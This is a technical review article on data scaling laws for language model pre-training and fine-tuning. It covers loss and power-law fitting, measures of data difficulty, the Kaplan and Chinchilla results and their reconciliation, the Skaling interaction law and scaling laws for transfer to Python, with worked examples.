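# Data scaling laws for fine-tuning language models: the effects of dataset size and difficulty

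## Loss, power laws, fine-tuning and difficulty

A data scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that describes how a machine-learning model's error falls as its training set grows. Researchers use these laws to plan the large training runs that produce language models. Similar formulas describe fine-tuning, a much shorter second round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular task, such as translation or solving mathematics problems.

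A team budgeting for 10,000 fine-tuning examples would want to know how much another 10,000 would help and whether it matters if they are easy or hard.

The effect of adding fine-tuning examples has been measured, and it depends heavily on the task. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, increased the dataset from 5,000 to 15,000 examples on two commercial tasks, using models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Error fell by about 20% on one task and about 8% on the other, with little difference between model sizes. If each doubling of the data reduces error by the same proportion, that reduction would be roughly 13% on the first task and 5% on the second. The effect of difficulty has been studied far less. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, varied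 it systematically together with dataset size.

### Training and loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, developers run the model on a huge body of general text and adjust its parameters, or weights, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually follows. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this process on examples that pair an input with a desired output, such as a question with a worked solution.

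The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss. For an input x and an output of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, it is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

When the loss uses natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A token that the model gave probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 nats, one given 1/10 has a loss of 2.30, and one given probability 1 has a loss of 0, so lower is better. Some studies report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 1 nat is a perplexity of 2.72, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

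Researchers commonly compute fine-tuning loss on the output alone, as *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does. They also compute it on held-out examples, which the model never saw in training, because a model can memorize its training set. Downstream loss is the loss on held-out examples of the task the model is being fine-tuned for.

The two common ways to fine-tune are full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 64, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA in all 72 paired comparisons, but LoRA recovered a median of 98% of the improvement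 from full fine-tuning.

An epoch is one pass over the whole training set. Dataset size normally means the number of distinct examples, so three epochs over 10,000 examples still count as 10,000. Some studies count tokens instead. The choice of unit matters because examples can differ greatly in length: the four datasets of O'Neill and colleagues differ by a factor of about 20 in output tokens per example.

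### The power law

The simplest data scaling law has one variable, the dataset size D:

L(D) = A/D^b + E

Here L is the held-out loss, and E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as D grows. Some loss is unavoidable because a text can usually continue in more than one reasonable way. A sets how far above E the curve starts, and the exponent b sets how fast that gap shrinks. The formula assumes a fixed model. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) stress that all three constants change with model size. Joint laws therefore include model size as a second variable.

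Each doubling of the data multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 2^−b, whatever the starting point. The table illustrates this with three invented curves, which all start at a loss of 1.000 nats with 10,000 examples.

| Training examples | b = 0.1, E = 0.5 | b = 0.3, E = 0.5 | b = 0.142, E = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20,000 | 0.967 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| 40,000 | 0.935 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
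| 80,000 | 0.906 | 0.768 | 0.744 |
| 320,000 | 0.854 | 0.677 | 0.611 |
| 10,240,000 | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.374 |

Increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 20,000 examples lowers the loss by 0.033 nats if the exponent is 0.1 and by 0.094 nats if it is 0.3. With an exponent of 0.1, a reduction of 0.094 nats requires increasing the dataset to 80,000 examples. Halving the gap between the loss and its floor takes about ten times as much data with an exponent of 0.3 and 1,024 times as much with an exponent of 0.1.

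Both exponents are realistic. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models for translation and summarization, scored them by perplexity, and fitted data exponents between 0.015 and 0.15. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted pre-training runs that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and found exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6.

The last column of the table shows how the floor can make the exponent look smaller than it is. Someone who saw only the losses at 10,000 and 20,000 examples, and assumed no floor, would fit the 0.3 curve with an exponent of 0.142. The fitted curve matches the 0.3 curve exactly at 20,000 examples. At 40,000 they differ by 0.009 nats, a gap that ordinary variation between training runs could hide. At ten million, the 0.3 curve gives a loss of 0.563, while the fitted curve gives 0.374.

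A power law with a floor, E, is curved on logarithmic axes, where researchers often look for a straight line. The steepness of the curve at any point is b × (L − E)/L, where L is the loss and b is the true exponent. When half of the loss is floor, the apparent exponent is half the true one, and it keeps shrinking as the loss approaches E. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a law for model size to six Pythia models, leaving out E changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

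### Fitting a curve and testing it

The point of fitting a law is to forecast an expensive run from cheap ones, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains. Researchers train the same model on several dataset sizes, measure the held-out loss each time, and search for the values of A, b and E that bring the curve closest to the measurements. With a known floor this would be easy. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives

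log(L − E) = log A − b log D,

a straight line with slope −b. In practice, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out, the floor is unknown. The search has to estimate all three constants together, and an error in one distorts the others.

Zhang and colleagues fitted their curve with what is now the standard method. They measured the misfit with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors but linear for large ones, so a single bad run affects the curve less. They then ran a numerical optimizer from a grid of starting guesses and kept the best result. Many starts are necessary because the optimizer can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

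A curve that fits the data well can still forecast badly. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built a synthetic set of training runs and found two curves that both came within 1% of the best possible fitting error. When extended to 300 times the original range, the curves differed by a factor of about 75 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. In four sets of real runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from a standard search differed by factors of 14 to 146. These laws had five constants and covered model size as well as data, so the figures do not apply directly to a curve with three constants, but the invented example shows that such a curve can have the same problem.

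A close match to the runs used for fitting is thus weak evidence that a curve will predict larger runs. A better test is to hold out the largest runs, fit the curve to the smaller ones, and compare its forecast with the actual results. Repeating runs with different random seeds also shows how much of the error is noise. The test is more demanding when the held-out runs are much larger than the rest. Zhang and colleagues held out their largest datasets, but for LoRA this meant predicting the loss at 100,000 examples from runs of up to 90,000, which is a much shorter extrapolation than predicting it at a million.

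Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling in *(Mis)Fitting* and found no consensus on how far a fitted law can be extrapolated. Many of the papers did not state how many data points they used to fit each law, and most of those that did used fewer than 50. The comparison of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples by O'Neill and colleagues has three points per curve. The formula has three constants, so no points are left to test the fit. They present the result as a local check, not a full scaling law.

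### Measures of difficulty

Counting examples is simple, but difficulty has no agreed definition. Liu and colleagues say that no universal measure exists, and they use three.

Their main measure of difficulty is the length of the reference solution, the worked answer that comes with the training example. For mathematics problems, this is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, the written steps that lead to the answer. They sorted problems into seven bands, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. Length is easy to compute and doesn't require a model. However, 10,000 "hard" examples by this measure contain many times more text than 10,000 "easy" ones.

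Another measure of difficulty is the base model's loss on the reference solution. A high loss means that the model assigns low probability to the solution's tokens, which may be because the reasoning is hard or because the writing style is unfamiliar.

The failure rate is the fraction of a model's attempts at a problem that fail, and it does not depend on the reference steps. Liu and colleagues calculated it from 32 attempts per problem by a 72-billion-parameter model. A problem that the model solves in 8 of 32 attempts has a failure rate of 0.75. The measure requires answers that can be checked, and it gives every problem that the model never solves the same failure rate of 1, even if some are harder than others.

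Human difficulty labels are older than any of these measures. Some science questions are labeled with the school grade in which pupils encounter them, and experts can also rate questions directly, for instance as easy, medium or hard.

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It starts from a table of which test-takers answered which questions correctly, and estimates an ability θ for each test-taker and a difficulty β for each question. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

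P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)).

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% chance. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied the method with language models as the test-takers, using 4,354 to 5,870 models for each of six benchmarks. The resulting score reflects a population of models, whereas a failure rate usually reflects one. The researchers also tried versions with more constants, but one of these versions gave questions that no model could answer a difficulty near the middle of the scale.

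An arithmetic problem shows how the measures can conflict. Suppose one training example for 4,837 × 7,269 gives only the answer, 35,160,153, while a second writes out the partial products (33,859,000, 967,400, 290,220 and 43,533) before adding them up. The second example is harder by solution length but probably easier by model loss. A model that has to produce the answer at once can do little better than guess the middle digits, with a loss of up to 2.3 nats per digit, while each step of the written-out version is a small calculation. Failure rate, school grade and item response theory rate the two examples as equally difficult because they measure the difficulty of the question, not the solution.

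Difficulty measures that score the question can also conflict with each other. Kordi and colleagues describe a third-grade question about a rolling ball pushed in the direction of its motion. By item response theory, it is in the hardest tenth of its benchmark, and three large models all answered it incorrectly. A claim such as "hard data works better" therefore means little unless its author names the difficulty measure.

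### What an experiment can vary

A study of fine-tuning data can vary the number of training examples, their difficulty, or the difficulty of the test examples, and the effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a team trains on 10,000 school-level problems, then adds 10,000 competition problems and sees its loss on a competition test fall. The gain could come from more data or from harder data. Training on 20,000 school-level problems for comparison would help separate the two. Even if the mixed set gives a lower loss than the school-level set on the competition test, it might give a higher loss on a school-level test.

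Most scaling-law experiments vary only the number of training examples. Zhang and colleagues, for example, drew random subsets of each dataset, which keeps the proportions of easy and hard examples roughly constant as the set grows. Kordi and colleagues instead varied the difficulty of both the training and test examples while keeping the number of examples fixed. They split each benchmark into ten equal bins by difficulty, trained on one bin and tested on the others. The bins are small, with about 130 examples each for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

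Liu and colleagues trained models on synthetic word problems, varying the dataset size and the number of arithmetic operations each problem requires. They tested the models on 50 problems at each level from 2 to 20 operations. With enough dataset sizes at each training difficulty, one can fit a separate curve L(D) for each difficulty, using the same test problems throughout, and see whether difficulty changes A, b or E. If it changes only A, the same difficulty is best at every dataset size. If it changes b or E, the curves can cross, so the difficulty that gives the lower loss with 10,000 examples may give the higher loss with 100,000.

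## 2017 to 2022: splitting a fixed compute budget between model size and data

The one-variable law L(D) assumes a fixed model, but a developer who pre-trains a model from scratch also has to choose its size. A larger model needs more compute for each training token, so with a fixed compute budget it can train on fewer tokens. The best-known scaling laws come from attempts to find the best balance between model size and data.

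*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) tested machine translation, language modeling, image processing and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power law with more training data, with exponents that existing theory did not explain.

### The 2020 laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They left embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, out of the parameter counts, and this choice later proved important.

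They first fitted a separate power law to each resource, for cases where the other resources were plentiful:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants. The law for C assumes the best model size for each compute budget. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by about 6%, and doubling the compute by about 3%.

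For the data curve, Kaplan and colleagues trained one model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of WebText2 and stopped each run when the test loss no longer fell. None of their three laws includes a minimum loss. They knew that the loss had to level off eventually, but they saw no sign of this in their runs.

They then combined model size and data in a joint formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(0.076/0.103) + D_c/D]^0.103

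The data exponent is slightly different here because they refitted all the constants. With unlimited data the second term vanishes, leaving only the effect of model size, and with an unlimited model the first term vanishes, leaving only the effect of data. The inner exponent, 0.076/0.103, is about 0.74, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid extra overfitting. The formula fitted well except on the smallest dataset, which had about 20 million tokens and only 40 weight updates per epoch. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples with 1,000 tokens each would be half that size, but researchers later adapted the formula to fine-tuning by adding transferred data to D.

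To divide a compute budget, Kaplan and colleagues used a different formula, which describes how the loss falls during a single run on plentiful data:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

S is the number of weight updates, adjusted for the amount of data in each update. The second term's exponent is ten times as large as the first's, so that term shrinks quickly and further training soon lowers the loss very little. Reaching a given loss therefore takes the least compute with a large model whose training stops while its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. In their runs, the best model size grew with compute as C^0.73, so the amount of data grew only as C^0.27. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

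They also noticed that their laws conflict at larger scales. If data grows as slowly as they recommended, L(C), the loss predicted from compute, eventually falls below L(D), the lowest loss possible with that much data. The two curves cross at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one law must fail by that point.

The advice influenced the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Later models mostly had more parameters but were trained on about the same amount of data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

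### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split between model size and data.

- **Best run at each budget.** They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50 and the best dataset size also as C^0.50.
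- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, so that a larger model saw fewer tokens. At each budget the loss forms a valley when plotted against model size, and the bottom of the valley marks the best size. The exponents were 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for data.
- **A fitted formula.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all these runs. It gave exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data.

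The equation has become the standard joint scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is again the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data.

For a fixed model, the first two terms are constant, so the equation reduces to the one-variable law with B in place of A and a floor of E + A/N^a. The floor of a single model's data curve therefore includes some loss that a larger model could remove.

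All three methods implied that Gopher was much too large for its compute budget, with estimates of the best size ranging from 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. It did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four. It also had lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied text.

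The formula accounts for this result. For Gopher, it gives about 0.05 nats of extra loss from limited model size and 0.25 from limited data. For Chinchilla, the size term rises to 0.08 but the data term falls to 0.16, so the predicted loss is about 0.06 nats lower.

Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and a slightly different tokenizer, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effects of model size and data. Its training text was four times as large and therefore more likely to include some of the test material. For this reason, Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the language-modeling results than on MMLU and similar tests. They also ran a smaller comparison at 10^21 operations, where their first method gave an optimal size of 2.86 billion parameters and the 2020 law gave 4.68 billion. They trained one model close to each size, and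 the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### Deriving the optimal split

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which produces the predictions, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, costs about twice as much. Total compute is therefore

C = 6ND.

A fixed budget leaves only one free choice, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the joint law gives

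L = E + A/N^a + B × (6N/C)^b.

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

−aA/N^(a+1) + bB × (6/C)^b × N^(b−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and replacing C/(6N) with D gives a simpler condition:

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

At the best split, a 1% increase in model size and a 1% increase in data lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D gives

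N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b))

where G = (aA/(bB))^(1/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, model size and data should both grow as the square root of compute. If they differ, the resource with the larger exponent should grow more slowly, because its share of the loss shrinks faster.

In the 2020 laws, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them, data has a larger exponent than model size, so a given relative increase in data lowers the loss more. Yet Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending mostly on size. Their derivation does favor size, but the exponents alone don't justify such a strong preference. Minimizing the 2020 joint formula under C = 6ND makes model size grow as C^0.58. The recommended C^0.73 came from the formula for the loss during a training run.

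The table shows what each estimate implies for a developer whose compute budget grows tenfold.

| Estimate | Model size | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, best run at each budget | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |

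The gap widens as the compute budget grows. For a thousandfold increase, the 2020 advice is to make the model about 155 times as large and use 6.5 times as much data, while an equal split increases both about 32 times. However, Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

### Why the two studies disagreed

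Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. Early in such a run, the learning rate has hardly dropped, so the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop at that point. This makes training on less data look worse than it is. Two studies from 2024 tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the disagreement.

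Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to leaving embedding parameters out of the count. Embeddings make up most of a very small model but only a tiny part of a large one. By their approximation, fitted to the Chinchilla models, a model with 100,000 non-embedding parameters has about 2.3 million parameters in total, while one with 1 billion has about 1.05 billion. Between these two models, the non-embedding count grows 10,000-fold, but the total grows only about 450-fold. Leaving out embeddings therefore exaggerates how fast the best model size grows with compute.

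To measure the effect, they used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models in the size range of the 2020 study. When they left embeddings out of the parameter count, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, the exponent for model size was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. With embeddings included, the same constants give 0.46 or 0.51. They also trained five real models, all under 5 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.74 without embeddings and 0.49 with them.

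The missing floor also distorted Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of how fast loss falls with compute, C. They had found that loss falls as C^−0.057 when the amount of data per update is fixed, whereas the Chinchilla formula implies an exponent between 0.155 and 0.178 for the loss above its floor. When Pearce and Song fitted the artificial curves without embeddings or a floor, they got 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 2020 value of 0.057.

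In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used over 900 real training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first imitated the 2020 setup on two collections of web text, then corrected one feature at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each step.

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
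|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Including the cost of the output layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuned optimizer settings, constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Kaplan and colleagues had left the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each token, out of their compute estimates. The estimates were therefore far too low for the smallest models in this set. Warmup, the opening stretch of a run in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens in the 2020 setup, longer than the entire optimal run for some small models. The last step mainly adjusted the batch size, the amount of data in each update, which had been so large that small models received only a few hundred updates. Matching the learning-rate schedule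 to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought decisive, moved the exponent by only about 0.03.

The two explanations overlap but give different weight to parameter counting. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, including the output layer closes less than half of the gap. The explanations differ partly because Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured at a fixed batch size, while Pearce and Song tried to explain the 0.73 that remained after a correction for batch size.

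In the reproduction of the 2020 study, power laws with the wrong exponents still explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the best model size. The exponents were wrong because of how the researchers had trained and counted the small models. Comparing fine-tuning runs on small and large datasets can also produce a wrong exponent that fits well, if the training settings suit only one of the dataset sizes.

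### Refitting the Chinchilla formula

The 2022 study also had an error. Its fitted formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, in line with the study's other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated this mismatch in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 runs from the position and color of the points in a published graph. They dropped five outliers and fitted the same equation to the rest.

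| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

They identified two causes. The published paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. More seriously, Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting errors instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the numerical search for the best constants stopped before reaching the best fit. They later confirmed this mistake.

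The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported an implausibly narrow range for the model-size exponent from this method, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, while the original study probably had fewer than 500.

With the new constants, the best model size grows as C^0.51, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. For Gopher's budget, the formula gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which nearly match those of the Chinchilla run. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed the recommended split of compute.

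The new constants changed the estimated value of additional data more than they changed the advice. Each doubling of the data removes 22% of the data term, up from 18% under the original constants. The predicted advantage of Chinchilla over Gopher shrinks from roughly 0.05 nats to 0.03. B grew fivefold and still has a standard error of about 1,300, because increases in B and b largely cancel out over the range of the data. Anyone who uses these constants to estimate the value of more data should take them all from the same fit and expect a wide margin of error.

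### The interaction between model size and data

The Chinchilla formula adds the effects of model size N and data D, so it predicts that going from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowers the loss L by the same number of nats in a small model as in a large one. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the effect of extra data changes as the model grows, is therefore zero.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta tested whether loss can be written as a function of model size N plus a function of dataset size D in *Skaling* (2026). They used Farseer, a published set of 404 runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and datasets of 1 to 512 billion tokens. Around each run, they fitted a smooth surface to the losses of neighboring runs and calculated its mixed derivative with respect to N and D. The derivative was mostly negative, which means that extra data usually helps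 larger models more. It was also non-zero across the whole grid, so no formula that adds a function of N to a function of D can reproduce the results, because the mixed derivative of such a sum is always zero.

Their alternative, the Skaling law, has one additional constant, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The outer exponent comes from the 2020 joint formula, but Kaplan and colleagues had tied it to the inner exponents, and here it is free. If u stands for the sum inside the brackets, the mixed derivative is

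∂²L/∂N∂D = k(k−1) × u^(k−2) × (aA/N^(a+1)) × (bB/D^(b+1)).

Every factor except k − 1 is positive, so the derivative is negative when k is between 0 and 1. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45 on Farseer and on SK-Grid, a set of 134 runs that Videau and colleagues trained themselves. SK-Grid covers models with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and datasets of 316 million to 316 billion tokens.

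They fitted both formulas to part of each grid and used them to predict the loss of the remaining runs. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the measured loss.

| Runs to predict | Farseer, Chinchilla | Farseer, Skaling | SK-Grid, Chinchilla | SK-Grid, Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
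| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Larger models and more data | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The Skaling law cuts the error by about half or more in every row except the last. In that row, the gain on Farseer is within the variation between repeated fits, and the large gain on SK-Grid is based on only three runs. Extra flexibility alone does not explain the improvement, since an older formula with nine constants did worse than the Skaling law in all these comparisons.

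The new law also works when fitted to experiments that use less compute. Videau and colleagues fitted it to small models trained on many dataset sizes and to many model sizes trained on small datasets, leaving out large models trained on large datasets. On Farseer, this took a tenth of the compute. The error within the fitted range was 0.85%, compared with 2.51% for the Chinchilla formula fitted to the same runs.

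The strength of the interaction varies, though. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was about 0.77, and the two formulas predicted about equally well. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in training settings may partly explain this, since poorly tuned runs can hide or distort an interaction.

The new constant also makes the floor, E, harder to identify. On Farseer, the fitted E fell from 0.45 with the Chinchilla formula to 0.03 with the Skaling law, and on SK-Grid it fell from 1.75 to 1.14. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the true floor on Farseer is near zero, because a low k and a high E both flatten the curve and none of the runs is large enough to separate their effects.

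For a single model, the Skaling law implies that the data exponent changes with dataset size. When data is very scarce, the gap between the loss and that model's floor shrinks as D^−(bk), but when data is plentiful it shrinks as D^−b. With the constants from SK-Grid, the apparent exponent rises from about 0.2 to 0.63 as the dataset grows. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different exponents because they used different ranges of dataset size.

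The rule for dividing compute keeps the same form, because raising the bracket to a positive power does not move its minimum. But the fitted constants change, so the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters changes too. At 2 × 10^25 operations, about ten times the compute of the largest Farseer-based estimates, the Chinchilla formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the Skaling law gives between 20 and 40. The best ratio falls as compute grows on Farseer but rises on SK-Grid, so neither trend is a general rule.

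### More of the same data

In all these studies, a larger dataset meant a larger sample of the same kind of text. Kaplan and colleagues took subsets of WebText2. Hoffmann and colleagues used a fixed mix of 45% general web pages, 30% books, 10% news, 10% text from the C4 web collection, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. SK-Grid used 60% educational web text, 30% code and 10% mathematics throughout. The Chinchilla experiments also stayed largely within one epoch, so most of their text was new to the model and they did not measure the effect of repeating data.

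Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on other text, including books and Wikipedia. The loss there was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2. This shows that improvement on one kind of text carries over to others, but the training text was always WebText2.

The best way to divide compute changed little when Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget method on C4 alone and on code alone. The model-size exponents were 0.50 and 0.53, close to the 0.49 of the full mixture. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite work from the AI company DeepSeek which found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality data. Changing the training text can affect the loss curve much more. When Videau and colleagues fitted a version of Farseer trained on code, k rose from 0.41 to 0.77.

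The fitted constants therefore depend on the kind of text as well as the type of model. The formulas have no variable for the difficulty of the text. If a developer replaced half of a training set with harder text of the same length, N and D would stay the same, so the predicted loss would too, even if the actual loss changed.

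## 2021 to 2024: how much fine-tuning data pre-training replaces

Scaling laws for pre-training describe models that start from random weights. In fine-tuning, some of what the model learned from general text carries over to the new task, so a scaling law for fine-tuning has to account for both the general text and the task examples. The first such law expressed the benefit of the general text as an equivalent amount of task data.

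### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained transformer language models to predict Python code. They trained some models from random weights on Python alone. They pre-trained others on general text from the web, books and Wikipedia, and a third group on an equal mix of text and non-Python code, such as C, Java and JavaScript, before training them on Python. The Python data consisted of 22 billion characters from public software repositories, with 3% held out for testing. They varied both the model size and the amount of Python by a factor of about 10,000, and stopped each run when the held-out loss no longer improved.

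"Scaling Laws for Transfer" measures the benefit of pre-training by comparing how much data models need to reach the same loss. Suppose a pre-trained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python. The curve for models of the same size trained from scratch shows how many characters they need to reach that loss. Subtracting D_F from this number gives D_T, the effective data transferred. If the pre-trained model needs 1 million characters and the model trained from scratch needs 50 million, D_T is 49 million.

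Web text contains some Python, which could explain part of the benefit of pre-training on it. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to 0.3% of the pre-training text, roughly the amount that could by itself explain how well their larger models predicted Python before any fine-tuning. If the Python already in the text explained the whole benefit, the addition should have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead grew by a factor of 4.5, so they concluded that most of the benefit came from the non-Python text.

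When Python was scarce, a simple formula described the results:

D_T = k × D_F^a × N^b

N is the number of parameters, again without embeddings. "Scarce" means at most 10% of the data that a model needs to come within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited data. The constants depended on the pre-training data.

| Pre-training data | k | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
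| Half text, half other code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The exponent for model size is the same in both rows. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it depends on the type of model and the target data, not on the pre-training data. They interpret the other exponent, a, as a measure of how far the pre-training data is from the task. Adding non-Python code to the pre-training data raises k elevenfold and roughly halves a, so the model starts with a larger advantage that grows more slowly as Python fine-tuning data is added.

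### A worked case

Take a model with 40 million parameters, pre-trained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. The two powers are 300,000^0.18 ≈ 9.7 and 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 774, so

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters,

or about 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues use the same case as an illustration, but they read the value directly off their measured curves and get a factor of about 1,000.

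An error of a factor of two is small for a formula that covers more than four orders of magnitude in model size and three in dataset size. The formula was fitted to the share of the total effective data that comes from transfer, which it puts at 99.8%, compared with 99.9% from the curves. A team can use the formula to estimate whether pre-training is worth ten times its fine-tuning data or a thousand times, but it's too coarse for deciding whether to buy twice as many examples.

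The next table repeats the calculation for more Python and for a larger model, assuming that the formula still holds in each case.

| Parameters | Characters of Python | Effective data transferred | Ratio to fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | 72 |
| 40 million | 30 million | 326 million | 11 |
| 400 million | 300,000 | 342 million | 1,140 |

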